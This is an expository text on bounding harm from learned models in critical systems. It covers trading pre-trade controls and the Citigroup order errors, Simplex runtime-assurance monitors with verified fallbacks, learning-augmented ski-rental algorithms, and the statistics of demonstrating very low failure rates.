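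A position cap limits how much a firm can lose on a wrong forecast. Suppose a wrong forecast makes a program buy $500,000 of shares 100 times a second. After a minute it holds $3 billion of shares, and if the price then falls 2%, the firm loses $60 million. With a $20 million cap, the program has to stop after 40 orders, or 0.4 seconds, and the firm loses $400,000 from the same fall. The cap works equally well if the cause is a software fault or a typing error, so the firm doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong.

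However, the cap limits the position, not the loss. A 10% fall in price would cost $2 million. A program that sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, has no maximum loss because the price can rise without limit. The firm still has to estimate how far prices might move, but it doesn't have to know how good its model is.

### The checks an order meets

Suppose a program generates an order to buy 5,000 shares at $100 each, worth $500,000 in total. Firms arrange their checks differently, but the order might go through them in this sequence.

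1. A *price collar* rejects orders priced too far from the current market price. With a 5% collar, the firm's system rejects any offer to buy above $105. The SEC's example of an error is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so a limit on value would not catch the mistake.
2. A *maximum order value* rejects any single order above, say, $1 million.
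3. A *maximum order volume* limits the number of shares. It helps when the price data are wrong. If the feed shows the $100 share at $1, an order for 500,000 shares appears to be worth $500,000 but would cost $50 million. A limit of 20,000 shares stops it.
4. A *message limit* caps how many new orders, changes and cancellations the program can send in a given time. A program that places and cancels orders without ever trading may stay within every limit on value and still flood an exchange.
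5. A *throttle on repeated execution* counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of times, it switches the strategy off until an authorised person turns it back on.
6. A *credit or capital threshold* adds up exposure across all orders, stocks and exchanges. Credit refers to a customer's trading and capital to the firm's own. If 40 strategies rely on the same faulty data and each buys $5 million of shares, each order may look normal, but the firm ends up with $200 million.
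7. A *kill function* cancels the firm's open orders and stops new ones. It can't undo completed trades, so the firm still has to hold or sell whatever the program bought.

### What the US and EU rules require

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It ended naked access, in which some of them let customers trade under the broker's identifier with no checks, relying on the customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

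The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a firm to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The firm must also reject orders that breach price or size limits or look like duplicates. It must have direct and exclusive control of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

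The rule contains no dollar figures. Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a firm sets the threshold using its reasonable business judgment, but must be ready to show why it chose the number and how it meaningfully limits the exposure. The rule covers a market maker's quotes as well as ordinary orders. It doesn't cover futures, so it would not apply to the interest-rate strategy that Spears and colleagues tested.

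The SEC also told firms to count orders towards a threshold as they enter the market. One commenter wanted firms to count only completed trades, but the SEC rejected this because the control could then react too late. In the example above, if reports of completed trades reached the control a second late, the program would send another $50 million of orders before the control registered the first $20 million, and the position could reach $70 million.

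Many fast strategies cancel most of their orders, though, so counting every order in full overstates the exposure. The SEC lets firms discount open orders by the likelihood that they will execute, using a reasonable model whose accuracy the firm keeps checking. This makes the cap depend on a prediction again, and that prediction is likely to be most wrong when the market is moving against the firm. Suppose one order in ten usually executes, and the firm counts each $500,000 order as $50,000. Under a $20 million cap, the program can have 400 buy orders open, worth $200 million. If the price suddenly drops, other traders may rush to sell and fill all 400. A 2% fall then costs the firm $4 million, ten times the loss on a $20 million position.

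The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards under its main law on financial markets, MiFID II. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026), from the EU's markets regulator, explains the requirements. Firms that trade by algorithm must apply the first five checks listed above, from price collars to throttles, to every order. A firm can leave out a check that doesn't suit its trading or whose job another check already does, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment. Firms can't rely only on the exchange's limits. RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring, both by the trader in charge and by a risk function independent of the trader. Their responses to an alert can include cancelling orders, withdrawing from the market and using the kill function.

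Like the SEC, the EU leaves the size of each limit to the firm. A firm could therefore have every required control and still set the limits too high to prevent a large loss.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA wrote its briefing after a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had controls but that their practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is guidance and doesn't bind firms or national regulators.

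ESMA distinguishes two kinds of control. A *hard block* stops an order. The trader cannot override it, even with someone else's consent, and neither can the trading desk. Changing the limit requires a thorough review that involves the firm's risk and compliance staff. A trader also shouldn't be able to get around the block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory under RTS 6.

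A *soft block* has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may still go ahead. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but doesn't require them. It suggests that the trader should have to take an active step to proceed, such as re-entering the order details, and that the staff who monitor trading should be alerted when warnings repeat.

Hard and soft blocks are both useful. If a firm's normal orders are below $1 million and its largest legitimate order is $10 million, a hard block at $1 million would stop legitimate orders, and one at $10 million would let through a $9 million mistake. Adding a soft block at $1 million to the hard block at $10 million would warn traders about such a mistake, but this helps only if they read the warnings.

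Hard blocks must cover large orders that are split up as well as single orders. Programs often cut a large order, the *parent*, into small *child* orders to avoid moving the price. If a firm checks only the children against a $1 million limit, a $200 million parent can get through as 1,000 orders of $200,000. ESMA expects firms to check the parent and each child, and to compare the running total of the children with the parent, in case the slicing program gets stuck in a loop and keeps sending orders.

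A bug, not a learned model, caused an incident of this type at Citigroup's London trading company in May 2021. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, the company's software began sending orders in one share at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. When staff cancelled the parent order at 14:45, the software had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Months earlier, engineers had switched off a check on parent orders because another system already performed it. Because of the bug, this also disabled the checks on child orders for duplicates, volume and price. The staff monitoring the program received no alert, because the control that should have produced it was off.

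### The Citigroup error of May 2022

A year later the same company made a much larger mistake, which also involved no machine learning. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, and the Prudential Regulation Authority both investigated it, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened almost minute by minute.

On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares. The tool that could have listed the shares to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in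 13 countries.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value of the order, calculated as the number of units times the previous day's index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 the system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. One soft block was supposed to warn about any basket of orders above $100 million, but without the price feed it displayed only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Wave notional is the total value of the basket. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading them all.

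Traders could not override the hard blocks, which rejected any stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares and so cancelled 58 orders. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Those orders went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day. The table shows what happened to the basket, with rounded figures.

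| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Algorithm rejected (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that no control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The staff responsible for monitoring did not notice the problem. The algorithm generated 284 alerts for orders above $25 million, but the team that normally watched them was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate them. Its staff were calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

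The trader found the error first. At 09:07, a risk screen showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it had bought, and the figure was rising quickly. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, and by 09:10:30 the company had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

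The automatic controls stopped about $411 billion of the $444 billion. The soft warnings, the final confirmation and the monitoring alerts all depended on someone reading them, and all failed. The selling algorithm was slow enough that it had sold less than 1% of the orders it received when the trader cancelled. A program that trades in milliseconds would not have left 14 minutes to find the mistake.

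The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, later set at $4 billion, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. London's limits applied to each stock separately, so a basket could pass them even if its total value was far too large. A limit on each order relative to the stock's normal daily trading would also have prevented the incident. London had such a limit, but only for orders that bypassed the algorithm.

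Citigroup added both within two weeks. It also cut the limit for a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. But the basket limit of $4 billion is about 69 times the $58 million the trader intended. An order 50 times too large would have come to $2.9 billion, or about $8 million per stock on average, and would have stayed below both new value limits. The soft warnings or the limit based on normal trading would have had to catch it.

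In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had already reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks. That November, a trader closed a similar pop-up warning during a smaller incident and explained that traders saw it often. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that other traders had changed the maximum value on a quoting system about 985 times in just over a year, including 31 increases, without knowing that they needed approval. A limit that traders can change themselves doesn't meet ESMA's definition of a hard block.

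The two regulators fined the company about £61.6 million in total. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on their internal servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Most also matched the limits to the type of algorithm and the asset.

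The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports weaknesses mainly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff didn't understand how they worked. Some firms' simulations of market conditions were unsophisticated or didn't appear to cover a wide range of scenarios. The FCA asked two firms to attest formally that they would make the required progress.

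The review is encouraging evidence that firms have controls, but weaker evidence that their limits are low enough. The FCA relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings, and doesn't publish the limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had also judged some important automatic checks to be well designed and effective in November 2020, 18 months before the $444 billion order.

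### Limits that stop good trades

Firms that commented on the SEC's proposal worried about blocking legitimate orders. Some said it is hard to tell a duplicate from a second genuine order, and others feared that strict thresholds would reduce the number of offers to trade. Caution can also waste capacity. In the SEC's example, a broker splits a customer's $1 million limit evenly across five exchanges, giving each $200,000. The broker can't shift unused credit from one exchange to another, so a customer who trades on only one can use just a fifth of the limit.

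Blocking an order can also leave a firm exposed. The Citigroup trader meant to reduce risk with a $58 million sale. If the trader had entered that order correctly and a control had blocked it, a 2% fall in European shares would have cost the company more than $1 million. A well-designed position cap would therefore let through orders that reduce a position, which requires the system to track what the firm already holds.

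Firms also come under pressure to loosen tight limits. One of Citigroup's controls suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error of May 2022. During the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that a 5% setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

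ESMA expects firms to recalibrate their limits periodically, and considers it good practice to adjust them during the day as market conditions change. This could keep outdated limits from being left in place, but limits that widen automatically in volatile markets allow more exposure when forecasts may be least reliable. A fixed maximum on the adjustable limit would contain this risk.

### Losses that stay under every cap

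A strategy can lose money quickly while staying within limits on order size, price and position. Suppose a model's forecasts are slightly too weak to cover trading costs, so that buying and then selling $500,000 of shares loses $50 on average. A program that does this ten times a second, selling each lot before buying the next, loses $500 a second, or $1.8 million an hour. Each order is small and close to the market price, and the position never exceeds $500,000, far below a $20 million cap. A throttle on the order rate could stop the program, but one set that low would also stop a profitable strategy that trades at the same pace.

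A limit on total losses for the day would work better. With a limit of $200,000, the program would stop after 400 seconds. But if the firm restarted it every morning with the same model, the firm could lose $50 million over 250 trading days without ever exceeding the limit. RTS 6's list of pre-trade controls doesn't include a daily loss limit, and Rule 15c3-5 doesn't specifically mention one, though the SEC describes the rule's requirements as a baseline that firms can exceed.

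The FCA said in its 2025 review that firms with strong controls still have to test their algorithms before using them. Calibration checks are one way to find a losing model, and records of how often the controls trigger can be another. ESMA expects firms to keep these records for each control and to use them when they review their limits. If a loss limit stops the same program every morning, the firm has good reason to examine the model.

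## Keep a guarantee that holds however wrong the prediction is: fallbacks and worst-case algorithms

A trading firm can stop a faulty program by blocking its orders, but an aircraft needs a steady stream of commands to keep flying. If a learned model flies it, something else has to be ready to take over. Supporters of worst-case guarantees accept that the model may output anything, and they want a proof that the machine will still stay out of danger. Where the harm is a cost, they want a proof that the cost will stay within a known multiple of the lowest possible.

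### A simple controller behind a complex one

NASA's experience shows why engineers hesitate to rely on a learned controller alone. From 2006 to 2008, it flew a control system that included a neural network which kept learning in flight. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the project raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009, NASA started another project to develop adaptive controls that engineers could understand and verify.

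Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way around this problem in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other, bubble sort, is slow but can be proved correct. The system runs the fast program first, letting it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort. The user therefore always gets a correctly sorted list, however badly the fast program performs.

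A command to an aircraft is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Sha's answer is to check where the command would take the machine. This design, the *Simplex architecture*, has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a learned model;
- a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and verified;
- a monitor that accepts each command from the first controller only if the fallback could still recover the machine afterwards.

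Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the resulting system as having the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of control software, neither of them learned. The normal controller is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was introduced. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

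Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that the fallback runs on time and works properly under every fault the designers have assumed. Separate code helps because a software fault can affect every identical copy at once. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to teams of learned programs, notes that this is the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants.

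### Where the monitor has to switch

Suppose a learned model drives a car towards a wall. The model can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the fallback is full braking at 5 m/s². A monitor checks the model's command every 0.1 seconds.

It isn't enough to check that the car hasn't hit the wall. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit it yet but certainly will. What matters is whether it can still stop. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a), so with d metres left it can stop only if

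v² ≤ 2ad

This inequality is the boundary of the safe region. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres. The monitor works as follows:

1. The car is 45 metres from the wall at 19.7 m/s, and the model commands full acceleration. The monitor calculates that 0.1 seconds later the car would be 43.0 metres away at 20.0 m/s. It would need 40 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the command.
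2. The model commands full acceleration again. This would put the car 41.0 metres from the wall at 20.3 m/s, and it would need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor rejects the command and the fallback brakes.
3. The car stops after 40 metres, 3 metres from the wall.

If the car can stop before the wall now, the monitor either accepts a command that leaves it able to stop or applies the brakes, which also leaves it able to stop. The same is true at every later check, so the car never hits the wall. This proof makes no assumption about the model's predictions or its training data.

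A designer can also avoid calculating the effect of each command by leaving a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to multiply the fastest rate at which the machine can approach the boundary by the time between checks. At 20 m/s and full acceleration, the car uses up its spare distance at about 32 metres per second, because it gets closer to the wall and needs more room to stop. The margin is therefore about 3.2 metres. At the second check the car has 3.0 metres to spare, so the monitor switches at the same moment as before.

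The designer also has to decide when to return control to the model. If the monitor does so as soon as a command passes the check, the fallback brakes for 0.3 seconds and the model then accelerates once more. That uses up almost all the spare distance, and the car stops 3 centimetres from the wall. In a *latched* design, the fallback keeps control until the car meets some further condition, such as having come to rest.

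The car's boundary has a formula, but most machines are too complicated for one. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the machine's next state and check that it ends somewhere safe. For a car, the safe end can be a standstill. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so their designers use a circle that the aircraft can fly indefinitely, and spacecraft designers use a safe orbit.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also prove, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, that checks made by simulation while the system runs can replace verifying the fallback in advance. In these designs, the fallback proposes a complete escape route, and the monitor checks it before letting the main controller continue. If the fallback fails to find a new route, the machine follows the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks in this way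 to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### What happened on aircraft

The best-known system of this type backs up a human pilot rather than a learned model. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and it takes control when that path, plus a buffer, meets the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

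Between 9 and 20 September 2024, engineers tested a gentler design on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used for autonomous flight research. As the aircraft nears a limit, the system blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly to a fallback. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This is good evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft outside a simulator. The commands again came from a human, though. In principle that makes no difference, since the proof doesn't depend on where commands come from, but a learned model might push against the limits more often than a test pilot, or in stranger ways.

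Tests with learned controllers are on a smaller scale. A safety shield can stop such a controller from doing something dangerous, but it can't make the controller good at its task. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tested a learned controller for agile drone flight with and without a shield that could, for example, make the drone back off. On one type of mission, the shield roughly tripled the success rate, from 7 and 6 of 36 attempts in two runs to 20 and 19. But even with the shield, the controller succeeded in only 94 of the 180 missions overall.

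### What overrides cost

An override can itself make a mission fail. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measured this for learned drone navigators that a supervisor could interrupt to avoid a collision. With one way of triggering the interruptions, an ordinary navigator failed about 47% of the missions that would otherwise have succeeded. The supervisor often handed back control in a situation from which the navigator didn't reach its destination. Versions designed to cope with interruptions failed between 24% and 38%. A developer who tests the learned controller and the fallback separately would miss these failures.

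False alarms can also lead people to switch off the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also measured how late pilots would choose to pull up, and counted an intervention as justified if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues say that being able to turn the system off made pilots trust it more.

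### When the monitor is wrong about the danger

The proof for the car assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and it can manage only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The monitor still switches at 43 metres, so the car hits the wall at about 27 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. With the Simplex architecture, the engineer does not have to trust the learned model, but still has to trust a model of the machine and its surroundings.

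The usual remedy is to plan for the worst conditions that the designer considers possible. A monitor that always assumes braking of 4 m/s² will protect the car on both wet and dry roads, but on a dry day at 20 m/s it will intervene about 10 metres earlier than necessary. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², the guarantee fails again. The designer therefore still has to decide which conditions to include in the worst case, which is the question Varshney raised about choosing a model.

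A safety constraint calculated from an inaccurate model can fail badly. *RAYA* (2026) tested several controllers on a small drone that flew six figure-of-eight loops in the airflow of two fans. In some flights a motor lost power, which the controllers' models left out, and in others the drone's aerodynamics differed from those models. One controller, which had a safety constraint of the type that the theory recommends, calculated from the uncorrected model, completed no missions. The researchers' own controller, which adds a learned estimate of whether the drone can still recover, completed all ten.

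This result challenges the idea that the safe part should be simple and should guard the learned part, since here the learned part had more information about the danger. But ten flights by the method's own developers are far from a proof, and in one of them the drone touched the floor before recovering. A controller that usually recovers is useful for a small drone, but it doesn't give a guarantee for every flight, as the Simplex architecture does when its assumptions hold.

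The monitor also protects only against dangers that someone has written down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave simulated vehicles faulty high-level commands and found that a monitor that keeps the vehicle safe was not enough to keep the mission correct, since a car can drive to the wrong place without hitting anything.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a complement to testing and verification before launch, most useful where the learned part can't be completely verified. This position seems sensible. Hobbs and colleagues add that some systems shouldn't use Simplex, because it brings extra cost and more components that can fail. If a simple controller can do the whole job, the engineer should use that alone.

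### Using a forecast without trusting it: the ski-rental problem

In many decisions, a bad forecast can't cause a crash but could make the cost very large. Computer scientists study a simple version of this, the *ski-rental problem*. A skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. Renting skis costs 1 a day, and buying them costs b. If she knew the number of days, x, she would pay the smaller of b and x. If b = 10, she should rent for a 5-day season and buy at the start of a 100-day one.

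Suppose a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, her best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. In the worst case the season ends that day and she has paid 2b − 1 instead of b, so she always pays less than twice the lowest possible cost. With a forecast, she could do better by believing it. But if b is 10, the forecast predicts a short season and she skis for 100 days, she pays 100 in rent instead of 10, and the ratio grows without limit for longer seasons.

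*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented at a conference in 2018) gives a rule that uses the forecast without depending on it. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for at least b days, she buys at the start of day λb; otherwise, she buys at the start of day b/λ (both rounded up). A good forecast therefore makes her buy earlier when the season is long, while a bad one can delay the purchase only until day b/λ.

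They prove two limits on what she pays compared with the best cost:

- at most 1 + λ times as much if the forecast is right, which they call *consistency*;
- at most 1 + 1/λ times as much however wrong it is, which they call *robustness*.

When the forecast is correct and the season is short, the skier rents throughout, which is the best she could do. When the forecast is correct and the season is long, she rents for fewer than λb days and then buys, so she pays less than λb + b. The best possible cost is b, so she pays less than 1 + λ times the best cost.

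Suppose the forecast is long but the season is short, and let k be the day she buys. If the season ends before day k, she has only rented, which is the best cost. Otherwise she has paid k − 1 in rent plus b. The best cost is at least k, because the season lasted at least k days and k is no larger than b. Since k is at least λb, b is at most k/λ. She has therefore paid less than (1 + 1/λ)k, which is at most 1 + 1/λ times the best cost.

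Finally, suppose the forecast is for a short season but the season is long. She rents for fewer than b/λ days before buying, so she pays less than b/λ + b. The lowest possible cost is b, so the ratio is again below 1 + 1/λ.

With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, she buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one. The limits are 1.5 and 3. The table compares her costs with those of a skier who believes the forecast and one who ignores it and buys on day 10.

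| Forecast | Actual season | Best cost | Believe the forecast | Ignore the forecast | Rule with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| Short | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long | 5 days | 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Short | 100 days | 10 | 100 | 19 | 29 |

The rule is a compromise, and in the third row it does worse than either alternative because the skier buys on the last day of the season. It helps in the fourth row, where a skier who believes the forecast pays 100. If the season had lasted 1,000 days, that skier would have paid 1,000, and the rule would still have cost 29.

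Forecasts are rarely exactly right or completely wrong, and Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit on cost that rises gradually with the error. If the forecast is 12 days and the season lasts 8, the error is 4 days and the limit is 2.5 times the best possible cost, which is 8. The skier actually pays 14, or 1.75 times the best cost.

### Choosing how much to trust the forecast

The number λ sets the balance between performance when the forecast is right and protection when it is wrong. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 if the forecast is right and 11 if it is wrong. At λ = 1, both limits are 2 and the forecast no longer matters.

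The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's past accuracy, but a good choice of λ does. Suppose every season were as bad as the limits allow, and the forecast were right with probability p. The average ratio for λ = 0.5 would be 1.5p + 3(1 − p), which is below 2 only if p is above two-thirds. A skier with a less accurate forecast should ignore it. Calibration therefore still matters, but a mistake about p can't make the skier pay more than the guarantee allows.

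Choosing the purchase day at random improves the balance when b is large. For λ = 0.5, the limits on the average cost are then about 1.27 and 2.54 instead of 1.5 and 3. These limits hold only on average over the random choice, so a single season can turn out worse. The 2018 version of the paper gave a limit for this method that was slightly too strong, and the authors later corrected it.

In some problems, forecasts can help without weakening the worst-case guarantee. *Learning-Augmented Query Policies* (Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues, 2021) studies how to find the smallest of several values with as few exact measurements as possible, when each value is known only to lie within a range. Without forecasts, no fixed method can guarantee fewer than twice the minimum number of measurements. With forecasts, the paper's method needs at most 1.5 times the minimum if they are correct and still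 at most twice the minimum if they are wrong. The paper also proves that no method that keeps the limit of 2 can guarantee less than 1.5 when forecasts are correct. *Online Algorithms for Multi-shop Ski Rental with Machine Learned Advice* (2020) extends the ski-rental rule to several shops and to forecasts from several models.

The same reasoning could apply to a power grid. Suppose an operator short of power can either import it for an extra $5,000 an hour or start an idle plant for a one-off $50,000. This is the ski-rental problem with b = 10 hours. With λ = 0.5 and a forecast of a long shortage, the operator imports power for four hours and then starts the plant. It pays $70,000, compared with $50,000 if it had started the plant at once. However wrong the forecast is, it pays at most three times the lowest possible cost. But the guarantee covers only money, and only if both options stay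 available. If neighbouring grids are also short and stop exporting, the operator may have to disconnect customers, and the guarantee does not limit that harm.

### A position that nobody can safely close

In trading, the obvious safe state is to hold no position, because a firm with no position can't lose money however prices move. A fallback for a learned trading program would therefore sell everything, but the firm can only do that if it finds buyers.

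The calculation resembles the one for the car. Suppose a firm can sell shares at s dollars a minute while the price falls by a fraction r of its starting level each minute. Selling a position of Q dollars takes Q/s minutes, and on average the shares go for half of the total fall below the starting price. The loss is

rQ²/(2s)

If a firm sells $10 million a minute while the price falls 2% a minute, it loses about $1 million selling a $31.6 million position. A firm that can afford to lose $1 million could therefore set its monitor to start selling, or to refuse further purchases, at $31.6 million. Doubling the position quadruples the loss, because the loss grows with the square of the position, as the car's stopping distance does with the square of its speed.

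The guarantee's weak point is the values assumed for r and s. An engineer can measure the physical limit of a car's brakes on a test track, but no such limit applies to how fast a price can fall, and the number of buyers depends on what other firms are doing. If half the buyers leave, the loss on the same position doubles to $2 million. If the price drops 10% before the firm can sell anything, the loss is at least $3.2 million. Both are most likely in a panic, when the fallback is most likely to be needed, and the fallback's own sales can make the fall worse. A firm that has sold borrowed shares faces the same problem when prices rise, because it needs to find sellers to buy the shares back.

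The ski-rental rule has the same weakness if the firm uses it to decide when to close a position, because the proof assumes that the closing cost, b, is fixed. If closing the position costs $20,000 on a calm day and $1 million in a panic, a firm that waits because the forecast is calm could pay 50 times what it would have paid at the start.

Hobbs and colleagues give stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading in the United States when the S&P 500 share index falls to certain levels, as another example of a "Plan B". A halt stops a faulty program from trading, but it also stops the firm from selling what it already holds, so it is more like switching off the car's engine than applying its brakes.

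For machines that can stop, circle or hand over to an older controller, a verified fallback seems the strongest protection against a learned model's errors, if its designer assumed bad enough conditions. Trading firms can rely on a fallback only while their positions are small compared with what the market can absorb. They therefore need position caps, which regulators leave them to set, and the caps should fall when buyers become scarce.

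## Require a demonstrated failure rate before relying on the model

An engineer with a good monitor and a verified fallback doesn't have to know how often a learned model fails. But many critical functions have no such fallback, and a trading firm's position caps limit the size of each loss but not how many losses occur. Some reliability engineers would therefore keep a learned model out of a critical function until someone has shown that it fails rarely enough, given the harm a failure could cause.

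The main reason to require a failure rate is that engineers who quantify the rest of a system's risk have no good grounds for exempting its software, as Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If a risk assessment includes failure rates for an aircraft's engines and hydraulics but not for its flight-control program, the total is too low by an unknown amount. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software with hand-written rules, but their statistical reasoning also applies to learned models because it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs.

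### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen n trials and no failure can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p she can't rule out satisfies

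(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, an engineer who observes 1,000 landings without a failure can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, she needs 3,000 landings without a failure. If one landing fails, she needs about 4,700 in total.

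The rule assumes that the test trials resemble actual use. It also assumes that the system doesn't change during the test.

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Civil aviation has the best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

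By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A hundred aircraft flying continuously would need 3,400 years. The target as Littlewood and Strigini quote it excludes software faults, and certifiers of airborne software have relied on good development practice instead of a measured rate.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also work out how reliable a program must be on each input to meet such a target. A flight-control program typically handles at least ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of failure during the flight below one in a billion, the probability of failure on each input must stay below about 3 in 10¹⁵. A program that handles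 more inputs per hour must be more reliable on each one to meet the same target.

Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for the same target is only 1.3 years if a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. Engineers can't test a day-ahead demand forecast this way, because they can score it only against demand that actually occurred, and ten years of records contain about 3,650 days. If the model made no dangerous error on any of those days, the rule of three supports an error rate below about one in 1,200 days.

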